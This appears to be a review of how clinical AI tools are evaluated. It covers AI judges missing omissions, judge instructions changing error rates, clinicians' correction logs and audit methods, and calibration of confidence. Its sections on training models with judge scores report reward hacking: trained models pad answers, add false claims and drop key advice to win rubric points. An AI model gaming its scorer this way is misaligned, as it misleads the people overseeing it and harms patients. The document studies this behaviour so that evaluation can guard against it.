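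In human audits of AI-written notes, missing information accounted for 54 to 86 per cent of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges can detect such omissions. They audited 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections and found that every one differed materially from the transcript of the consultation, so they could not use clinicians' own notes as the reference standard. Instead, they extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the note to match them, and made copies with one error each. The main test had 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered.

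The researchers built eight judges from one model. They asked each judge to assess either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, and to give either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. They used either a single response or eight combined. They then measured how often each judge rated the flawed copy below the intact note, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The judges scored 79 to 94 per cent when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission.

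A hospital would not have the intact note for comparison, which makes the task harder. The two designs with a yes-or-no question about completeness flagged 40 to 42 per cent of notes with a missing fact, but also 32 per cent of the intact notes. The designs that gave scores flagged at most 8 per cent of notes with a missing fact.

Fox and colleagues suggest that this happens because an omission leaves no text for the judge to check. The judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but the question "is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look for. Rewording the instructions or taking more votes made the judges stricter or more lenient, but not usefully better at telling the notes apart.

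Splitting the question into steps worked better. In one method, a model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. It caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7 per cent of the intact notes. A cheaper method that does both steps in a single call caught 36.9 per cent, still missing nearly two thirds, and raised false alarms on 6.2 per cent.

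Newer judges might do better. Fox and colleagues ran their eight designs with the model's extended reasoning turned off, and one of the designs caught about 20 per cent of the omissions, with few false alarms, when they tried it with a model from another family. Human reviewers also miss many errors. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. But the physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so AI judges seem to have a specific weakness with omissions.

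DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar weakness in judges of chatbots' answers to patients. They tested three models with several kinds of rubric on two sets of answers. In the first set, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges would have scored the complete one higher 49 to 56 per cent of the time. For the second set, 1,281 answers from HealthBench, the range was 50 to 66 per cent, but the reference standard was weaker because the researchers used another model to apply the physicians' criteria. To find 90 per cent of the incomplete answers with the judges' help, clinicians would have had to read at least 90 per cent of all the answers, no fewer than if they had picked answers at random.

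A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When judges and clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same omission only 24.6 per cent of the time. Their reasons were entirely different in 30.2 per cent of cases and partly overlapped in the rest. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who revised the answer using the judge's reasons would still have left out the clinician's warning. These percentages are approximate because a model compared the reasons, though DeLucia and colleagues gave it examples that two of them had labelled by hand.

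### How much the judge's instructions matter

A judge's verdicts depend heavily on what its instructions count as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave the same 142 consultations to three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a visit and write the note. A model then searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors. Two AI judges from different model families reviewed the 5,898 possible errors that seemed important enough, with a third judge to break ties, and confirmed 618.

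The researchers then had one of the judges review 1,295 of the candidates again, from about a fifth of the notes. They had originally told the judge to reject any candidate it could defensibly reject, and it had confirmed 9.3 per cent. This time they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable. With the same model, settings and evidence, the judge confirmed 79.0 per cent.

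Changing the judge's instructions raised the share of sampled notes with at least one confirmed error from 27.8 to 96.5 per cent. Two vendors with equally good scribes could therefore report error rates this far apart if their judges had different instructions. The choice of model also mattered. Under the strict instruction, the judge from the other model family found an error in 54.8 per cent of the notes.

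Neither instruction is entirely correct. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples without knowing what the AI judges had decided, and upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, so the strict review raised few false alarms. But they thought all 13 rejected candidates they saw were genuine errors, so the strict count left out some real ones. The researchers had picked those 13 from the rejected candidates the judges rated most important, so the result does not show how many errors the strict review missed overall.

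Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that evaluators fix the judge's full configuration before testing it, including the model version, instructions, rubric and any example answers. If the underlying model is updated, they treat the result as a new judge, even if the product's name stays the same.

### Choosing or training a system by the judge's scores

Abou Mrad and colleagues mainly argue that when a judge's scores decide which system patients get, the judge becomes part of the treatment it was meant to measure. If the judge misses an error, a team that keeps the highest-scoring version has no protection against that error and may even select for it. Training on the scores can have a stronger effect, because it repeatedly adjusts the model toward whatever the judge scores highly.

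Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. They trained a small language model on 12,519 medical questions, using a weak judge to score its answers in one run and a much stronger judge in another. Three leading models not used in the training then checked the results.

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the score from the three outside models levelled off. Among the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met, the share that all three outside models rejected rose from 39 per cent early in training to 65 per cent by the end. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

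The strong judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric was also incomplete. The three outside models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, which may be why the model learned to write longer answers with more false claims.

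Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, found that adding up points contributes to this. After they trained a small model on medical rubrics, its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

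The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the score changed. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore gain far more by adding items than it loses by leaving out the most important advice. The chest-pain example has the same weakness, but here training teaches the model to exploit it.

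Liu and colleagues then grouped related criteria so that an answer earned points only if it met all of them and avoided a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. After training with this rubric, the model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0, and 35.0 on HealthBench. Its score on the physicians' criteria was still much lower than before training. AI judges graded the outcomes in both training studies, and neither measured harm to patients. Both studies used much smaller models than clinicians now consult.

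Such problems can occur without retraining. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study by Afrasyab of an instruction meant to stop models from being overconfident when they lacked evidence. The instruction reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge, but by only 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. It also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that looked only at the first judge's safety score would have adopted the instruction.

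A judge may also choose the wrong version. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI judges with experts on German clinical texts. Replacing the experts with an AI judge changed the winner in 41.7 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, although the judge missed only 10.2 per cent of clinical errors. A judge that is fairly good at finding errors may still be poor at choosing the better of two texts.

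Training a system on a judge's scores doesn't always make it worse. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench until training ended, though HealthBench is itself a rubric. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention two reports on clinical models trained on judges' scores, both of which included blinded ratings by clinicians. But they found no study that prospectively compared training on judges' labels with training on clinicians' labels, using clinical measures independent of the judge.

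### A sealed test set

As a remedy, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using the judge to identify possible improvements but not to confirm them. The team sets aside a sealed test set of cases that nobody uses during development. Clinicians who did not help build the judge or choose the new version then compare the new version's answers to these cases with the current version's. They do not know which version wrote each answer or how the judge scored it. The team decides beforehand what result would justify the change, and reports harms and results for patient subgroups separately.

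This takes far less of clinicians' time than having them grade everything, because they grade answers only when the team has a version it hopes to release. If two clinicians each grade both versions' answers to 200 cases, at 10 minutes an answer, they spend about 133 hours in total. The judge can still make the thousands of earlier comparisons.

Clinicians also need to review a random sample of the outputs the judge passes. If they review only those it flags or marks as uncertain, they will never see the failures it misses. In the earlier example, Judge A flags nothing, so reviewing its flags would reveal no problems. But if 5 per cent of all notes are unsafe, clinicians who read 60 random notes it passed would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unsafe note.

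These requirements are sensible, but as Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet tested whether they are feasible or improve care. One of these researchers also co-founded a company that develops infrastructure for clinical AI. Even a sealed test with clinicians as graders measures only graded quality, so a team that wants to claim better patient outcomes has to measure those too.

A sealed test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a team sees that a new version did badly on questions about kidney disease and fixes that, the next result on the same cases will look better partly because the team has learned what is in them. Badano (2025) warns about the same problem with public benchmarks in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, where developers can improve performance on a particular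 test while making it worse elsewhere. Replacing some of the cases does not fully solve the problem if each round of results still guides the next revision. A team therefore needs fresh cases for each release decision, or a rule, set in advance, that limits how much it learns from repeated tests.

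## Reading the record of clinicians' corrections

Once clinicians start using a tool, they judge its output on new cases every day as part of their work. A doctor who deletes a wrong dose from a draft note has in effect graded the draft. A hospital that saves these corrections collects many expert judgments without paying anyone to grade.

The phrase "correction history" covers two records. The clinicians' log contains their edits, overrides and rejections of individual outputs. The developer's fault record shows which problems the developer found in the product, whether it told users about them, and what it changed. The main difficulty in reading both records is that they leave out errors nobody noticed.

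### What a usable log contains

Reviewers need to be able to tell what the tool produced, what the clinician did about it and whether she was right. For example, an AI scribe might draft a note with metformin at 1,000 mg twice a day, and the clinician might change the dose to 500 mg.

| Field | Example entry | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The full draft, before any edits | They can't tell from the signed note what changed |
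| Version | The model, instructions and software in use that day | A new version may make different errors |
| Action | Changed the dose from 1,000 mg to 500 mg | Editing, accepting, rejecting and ignoring a draft mean different things |
| Reason | Wrong dose | The doctor might instead have lowered the dose after the visit |
| Time spent | 40 seconds from opening the draft to signing | A few seconds on a long note suggests that she did not read it |
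| Later review | A second doctor confirmed 500 mg | The first doctor may have been wrong |

Real logs often lack some of these fields. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three commercial scribes they audited, so they could only date the notes, most from August 2026 and the rest from June. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply per-note edit figures for only 960 of them.

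The time clinicians spend editing is also hard to interpret. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied a scribe in 14 emergency departments. The researchers counted editing time from the first keystroke or cursor placement after the draft appeared until the clinician signed, leaving out any pause of more than 60 seconds. They also excluded notes with an editing time of zero as implausible. A doctor who reads a draft closely and changes nothing could therefore have the same editing time as one who signs it unread, and both notes might be excluded from the analysis. The researchers found almost no difference in editing time between AI-assisted and conventional notes (a median of 0.17 minutes), which is evidence about workload but not about how carefully clinicians checked the notes.

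A log of outputs also has no entry for a warning that a tool failed to give. If a sepsis alert never fires, the doctor has nothing to override. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) points out that if she then misses the sepsis, the incident report will record her omission and not mention the AI. The paper proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of a warning as reassurance, but offers it as a hypothesis and does not measure how common it is. To study such cases, a hospital would also have to log low-risk scores and patients without alerts.

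### Why a low correction rate is ambiguous

The correction rate is the share of outputs that clinicians change or reject. If each output is simply right or wrong, the rate depends on three quantities: the tool's error rate *e*, the chance *d* that a clinician catches an error, and the rate *f* at which clinicians override correct output. The correction rate is

$$e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

and the share of outputs with an uncaught error is $e(1-d)$. Two very different tools can have the same correction rate:

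| Per 1,000 outputs | Tool A: *e* = 10%, *d* = 30%, *f* = 2% | Tool B: *e* = 4%, *d* = 90%, *f* = 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 40 |
| Errors that clinicians catch | 30 | 36 |
| Correct outputs that clinicians override | 18 | 12 |
| All corrections | 48 (4.8%) | 48 (4.8%) |
| Uncaught errors | 70 (7%) | 4 (0.4%) |

Tool A leaves more than 17 times as many errors in patients' records as Tool B. Checking whether the corrections were justified would reveal little of this difference, because 63 per cent of the corrections to Tool A's output were justified, compared with 75 per cent for Tool B. To see the full difference, reviewers have to look at the 952 outputs that clinicians accepted from each tool.

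A falling correction rate is just as ambiguous. If Tool A's clinicians become careless and *d* drops from 30 to 10 per cent, the correction rate falls from 4.8 to 2.8 per cent. Uncaught errors rise from 7 to 9 per cent, but a hospital might take the lower correction rate as a sign that the tool has improved.

Hospitals had the same problem with older software that warned doctors about drug interactions and allergies. Karraz and Shahin cite a review by Meunier and colleagues of 41 primary care studies, which found that the most common barriers to using decision support were too many alerts and disruption to work. A doctor who overrides 90 of 100 alerts may be ignoring valid warnings or sensibly dismissing useless ones. If reviewers check the patients' records and find that 85 of the 90 overrides were appropriate, the hospital should fix the alerts. If they find that only 40 were appropriate,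 the doctor ignored 50 valid warnings.

### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit AI drafts. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9.0 per cent of the words in a note and left 14.9 per cent of notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. Specialty may explain some of this, since the median was 8.3 per cent in family practice and 34.4 per cent in otolaryngology, though the otolaryngology figure comes from only 21 notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians differed most in how they edited the history of the patient's illness and least in how they edited the physical examination. It also identified a small group who changed far more than everyone else, probably because they restructured whole drafts.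 A hospital's average can therefore change when different clinicians start using the tool.

The number of words changed is also a poor measure of how serious an error was. The vendor in the UC Davis pilot divided the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the length of the final note. By that measure, correcting a wrong dose in a 400-word note is a 0.25 per cent change, while rewriting a correct paragraph as a list might be a 20 per cent change.

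Clinicians sometimes add much more than they remove. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to drafts with a median length of 168 words, and deleted a median of zero. Some additions may have repaired omissions, while others may have been information the scribe could not have known, such as a result that arrived after the conversation.

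Clinicians also edit AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In the pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. An edit rate based only on sent messages would omit ignored drafts, although ignoring a draft may be the strongest form of rejection. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers did not record physicians editing drafts, but compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the message themselves.

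Most edits to notes affect their clinical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes in 33 specialties and identified 713 edited passages. Of these, 40.0 per cent involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3 per cent symptoms, 27.3 per cent medications and 25.9 per cent diagnoses. Only 11.6 per cent involved terminology and 7.2 per cent style. The researchers chose notes that clinicians had edited, so these figures do not show how often drafts need editing. The researchers also did not check whether the draft or the edit was correct.

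Clinicians give several reasons for these edits besides fixing errors. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same group interviewed 30 clinicians. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. More of them mentioned adding detail for their specialty (25), meeting billing and legal requirements (25), and making notes more professional and quicker to review (26). One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out, as legal protection in case the diagnosis changed. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text, they added hedges more often than they removed them. They may have been correcting an overconfident draft or protecting themselves, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which.

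Many edits also contain information that the tool never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 encounters from a commercial scribe and estimated that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes had at least one change that the tool's inputs did not support. For example, a clinician might add something she saw but did not say aloud. Such an edit can improve the note without implying that the scribe made a mistake. The estimate relies partly on AI analysis of the edits, and all the researchers have ties to Abridge, which sells a scribe.

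Editing does not always measurably improve a note either. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients and drafts a note and a message for a physician to approve. In simulated consultations, the physicians accepted 93.3 per cent of the messages, with or without edits, and often edited the notes, particularly the plan. Independent evaluators compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans. Many edits only shortened the notes. The result doesn't rule out that a few edits prevented serious harm, because an average over a small number of cases could easily miss them.

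### Errors in drafts and errors that survive review

Audits of drafts provide estimates of *e*, the tool's error rate. The UC Davis physicians rated 356 drafts from their own visits and reported that 18.0 per cent had an omission, 11.5 per cent contained invented information, and 9.3 per cent wrongly included or attributed information from the visit. They judged that 5.3 per cent of the drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned.

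About a third of those drafts had at least one problem, but physicians edited about 85 per cent of the notes for which the vendor had data. If the two groups of notes were similar, most of the edited notes had no error that a physician would have reported.

Fox and colleagues also found that about a third of drafts (31.3 per cent) had at least one confirmed error. The similarity may be a coincidence, because their figure depends heavily on the instructions they gave their AI judges. The errors were concentrated in allergies, medications and invented patient identity details. Two of the three scribes also produced physical examination findings for telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. In about a fifth of the drafts with errors, the only errors were invented identities or dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided.

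These studies examined drafts, so they do not show how many errors remained after clinicians had signed the notes. There is much less evidence on that. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each wrote a discharge note from this draft. Five removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but when the physicians wrote notes for the same cases by hand, they left out the same items 58 per cent of the time, so those items may not have mattered much.

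One false statement isn't nearly enough to estimate *d*, the chance that a clinician catches an error. Estimates from other settings differ greatly. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But in the study of AI-drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cited, physicians missed most of the planted errors. This is plausibly because speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, while a language model's errors tend to read well. A hospital therefore shouldn't use a catch rate measured on a different kind of tool.

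Comments from users can reveal what kinds of errors occur. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed 428 comments from 279 physicians, some of whom reported wrong immunisation records and invented examination findings. Such comments are useful as warnings, but they cannot provide an error rate because physicians do not notice or report every error.

### Finding the errors that nobody corrected

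The most direct method is to audit a random sample of accepted outputs. In the earlier example, auditors who checked 200 accepted outputs from each tool would expect to find about 15 errors from Tool A and one from Tool B. If they found none in a tool's sample, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate among its accepted outputs was below 1.5 per cent. The auditors should compare each output with the recording or transcript and the patient's record, since they cannot spot an omission by reading the note alone. They should also see accepted and corrected drafts mixed together, all in their original form, without knowing which is which. Otherwise, they may judge a draft less strictly because a colleague approved it.

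The UC Davis physicians needed a median of 38 seconds to enter their ratings, so a hospital could collect many of them. However, the physicians were rating drafts from their own visits, and a physician who overlooks an error when she signs may overlook it again when she rates the draft. An independent audit takes longer. Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend concentrating extra checks on findings where an error would do the most harm. Auditors can do the same by sampling more of the high-risk outputs, as long as they adjust for this when they estimate the overall error rate.

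Evaluators can measure *d* more directly by inserting known errors into drafts and counting how many of them clinicians correct. If they plant 50 errors and clinicians correct 15, the estimate of *d* is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 44 per cent. If the log contains 30 justified corrections per 1,000 outputs, the tool's error rate is about 0.03/0.30, or 10 per cent. The uncertainty in *d* alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 16 per cent.

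This estimate is useful only if planted errors are about as hard to notice as natural ones. If the planted errors were all absurd doses, clinicians would look more vigilant than they are. The planted errors should also include omissions, and clinicians should not know which drafts contain them, because they would read those drafts more carefully. Evaluators can plant the errors in notes for simulated patients. If they use real notes, the software has to remove any planted error the clinician misses before the note enters the patient's record.

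Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many errors remain when even the auditors miss some. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Here, two reviewers independently search the same outputs. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ genuine errors, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two doctors each review the same 200 accepted notes. The first finds 24 errors, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first doctor found 12 of the second's 20 errors, or 60 per cent. If she found 60 per cent of all errors, the notes contain 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 errors. Together, the doctors found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, so an estimated 8 remain that neither noticed.

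The method assumes that the errors one doctor finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both are likely to notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the notes contain 20 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and each doctor finds 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. Each doctor would find about 26 errors, with about 18 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 38 instead of 60. Evaluators should therefore usually treat the result as a minimum, or make separate estimates for different kinds of error.

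They also have to decide when two reviewers have found the same error, which can considerably change the number of errors they count. Fox and colleagues had 618 confirmed findings from several searches of the same notes, many of them duplicates. They counted about 265 distinct errors when a model grouped findings that a single correction would resolve, and between 352 and 529 when they grouped findings by the similarity of their descriptions.

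A hospital can also use the clinician who signed the note as one of the two reviewers, which avoids the need to plant errors. An auditor reads the original draft without seeing the clinician's edits and lists the errors in it. If the clinician corrected 9 of the 30 errors on the auditor's list, the estimate of *d* is 30 per cent.

To apply any of these methods to a log, evaluators first need to separate corrections of errors from other edits. Jeong and colleagues classify edits by whether they change clinical content, whether the tool's inputs support the change, and whether it reflects a personal preference. A hospital could ask clinicians to choose from a short list of reasons:

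- the tool stated something false
- the tool left out something that came up in the visit
- the clinician had information the tool did not
- the note needed billing or legal wording
- the clinician preferred a different style

A busy clinician may simply pick the first reason on the list, so reviewers should check a sample of her choices. Some disagreement is unavoidable. The eight trained coders in Guo and colleagues' study of edited notes had an average kappa of only 0.57, even after several rounds of practice.

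### What makes an old record misleading

A model update can make the log obsolete. In Shah and colleagues' tests, most of Hyperscribe's improvement came from changing the underlying models, so a log of corrections to the earlier versions would have been a poor guide to the later ones. An update can also introduce new kinds of errors that clinicians have not learned to look for, so both *e* and *d* may change.

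A change in the mix of patients can have a similar effect even if the tool stays the same. Suppose a scribe makes errors in 2 per cent of notes for routine visits and 12 per cent for complex ones. If the share of complex visits rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the overall error rate rises from 4 to 7 per cent. Reporting results separately for each kind of visit would show that the scribe had not become less accurate.

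Clinicians may also check less as they get used to a tool, particularly if it is usually right. Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring the shares of heavily edited and completely unedited notes to detect this early. But a rise in unedited notes could also mean the drafts have improved. Repeating a small audit or planted-error test every few months would help a hospital tell which is happening.

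The record also changes in meaning if the developer trains the tool on it. Jeong and colleagues tested such training by having three small models draft summaries of hospital stays from public hospital records. A larger model then simulated edits to the drafts, based on the summaries clinicians had actually written. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians', but the models also made more claims that their inputs did not support. If clinicians often add laboratory results that the model has not seen, the model can learn to invent plausible ones. When the researchers removed unsupported and personal edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to their inputs.

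Even with good filtering, the correction rate is no longer an independent measure of quality after this training, because the tool has learned to write what clinicians leave unchanged. That includes both correct statements and errors they fail to notice. Training on an AI judge's scores causes the same problem with errors the judge misses. The developer therefore needs evidence that was not used in training, such as an audit of accepted outputs by people who did not make the edits.

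### The developer's record of faults

A useful fault record lists each problem, the versions it affected, how the developers found it, when they told customers, and how they tested the fix. Shah and colleagues give some of this information for Hyperscribe, based on 107 comments from clinicians over three months. Eight comments reported that the system had attributed statements to the wrong person. In one case, it recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The developers traced such errors to vague instructions about identifying speakers, rewrote the instructions and switched speech-recognition providers. Such complaints then became much less common.

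Over the same period, error reports fell from 78.6 to 30.0 per cent of comments. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the fixes, which is plausible, but these are shares of comments, not notes. If clinicians reported 20 errors among 25 comments in one month and 20 errors among 65 comments in another, the share would fall from 80 to 31 per cent without any reduction in errors. A developer should instead report confirmed faults per 1,000 notes and how it looked for them.

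Developers can also record faults that clinicians never see. In the tests of Hyperscribe, 6.6 per cent of attempts to generate a note ran into at least one technical error. Automatic retries recovered from nearly all of these, so 99.6 per cent of attempts eventually succeeded. The recovered errors would not appear in a log of clinicians' edits, but a rise in their number could be an early warning of a problem.

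A long list of faults may mean that a product is bad or that its developer is good at finding and disclosing problems. Suppose two companies' scribes each write a million notes. The first scribe makes 500 serious errors, and its company finds and discloses 60 per cent of them, or 300. The second makes 2,000, and its company finds and discloses 5 per cent, or 100. The second company's record lists a third as many serious errors, although its scribe made four times as many. Similarly, a recall, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product already in use, is evidence of a serious fault, but also evidence that someone detected the fault and acted.

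A hospital can test how complete a developer's record is by comparing it with the results of the hospital's own audit. If the audit confirms 20 distinct faults and the developer had already listed 15 of them, the developer probably knows of roughly three quarters of the faults that such an audit can find. If the developer had listed only two, a short list would be weak evidence that the system has few faults.

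## Confidence, consistency and sources as signals for a single answer

A tool that is right on 95 per cent of routine questions and 45 per cent of unusual ones will score 85 per cent overall if a fifth of the questions are unusual. A doctor asking about a patient with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys can't tell from that average whether the tool usually gets questions like hers right. Even if she knew her question was unusual, she wouldn't know whether this particular answer was correct.

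A signal attached to an answer could help a clinician decide how closely to check it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time. If only one of them is less confident when it is wrong, only that model's users can tell which answers to check. Such signals come from the system itself, so evaluators have to test them on questions with known answers before anyone relies on them.

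### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right. To test this, evaluators group many answers by confidence and calculate the share of each group that is right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the group's average confidence. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

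Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Here is the calculation for 1,000 hypothetical answers:

| Answers | Confidence | Share right | Weight × gap | Wrong answers |
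|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 55% | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 90 |
| 300 | 80% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 | 90 |
| 500 | 95% | 85% | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 75 |
| 1,000 | | 74.5% | ECE = 0.09 | 255 |

Although the system's expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.09, 75 of the 500 answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence are wrong. If it were calibrated, only 25 would be wrong.

ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In this example, a system that gave every answer 74.5 per cent confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help a doctor tell which answers were more likely to be right. Evaluators measure separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC here is 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

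A developer can often correct the confidence figures afterwards. Relabelling the three groups as 55, 70 and 85 per cent would reduce the ECE to zero on these answers. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) reports that rescaling the probabilities of two small open models with a single parameter removed 82 to 93 per cent of their calibration error. Relabelling helps because the doctor would then expect 15 errors in every 100 of the most confident answers instead of 5. But the AUROC would still be 0.66, and the same 75 wrong answers would still be in the top group.

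Kelly's reliability promise depends on measurements like these. The measurements matter more if clinicians find displayed uncertainty persuasive. Psychologists at a Danish online clinic did, in interviews for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025).

### Asking the model or reading its probabilities

The simplest way to get a confidence level from a language model is to ask for one. Any model can be asked, but the method assumes that the model can identify its likely errors and express its uncertainty as a number. There are reasons to question that assumption. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant tends to worsen calibration. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

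Evaluators can also read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability of that token measures its confidence. The method assumes that text the model gives a high probability is also likely to be true. It works much better for a single letter than for paragraphs of advice, because the model could word the same advice in thousands of ways, each with its own tiny probability. Some companies also withhold these probabilities from their customers.

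*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 2,487 American exam questions. It used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Token probabilities did better for every model, but the difference for GPT-4o was small (0.09 versus 0.10).

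A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can also differ widely. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option with "insufficient information" in 500 medical questions. A small Llama model's stated confidence averaged 97 per cent, while its token probabilities averaged 28 per cent.

Changing a model's instructions can also change its confidence. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* measured models' confidence by how concentrated their likelihood estimates were when they tried to locate the source of epileptic seizures. Adding examples of an epileptologist's reasoning raised this measure by 21 per cent. A hospital that rewrites a tool's instructions should therefore retest the tool's calibration.

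### Whether newer models are better calibrated

On exam questions, the best models of 2025 were clearly better calibrated than GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a public collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. The ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, 90.4 per cent, but its ECE was 0.094 because it was overconfident.

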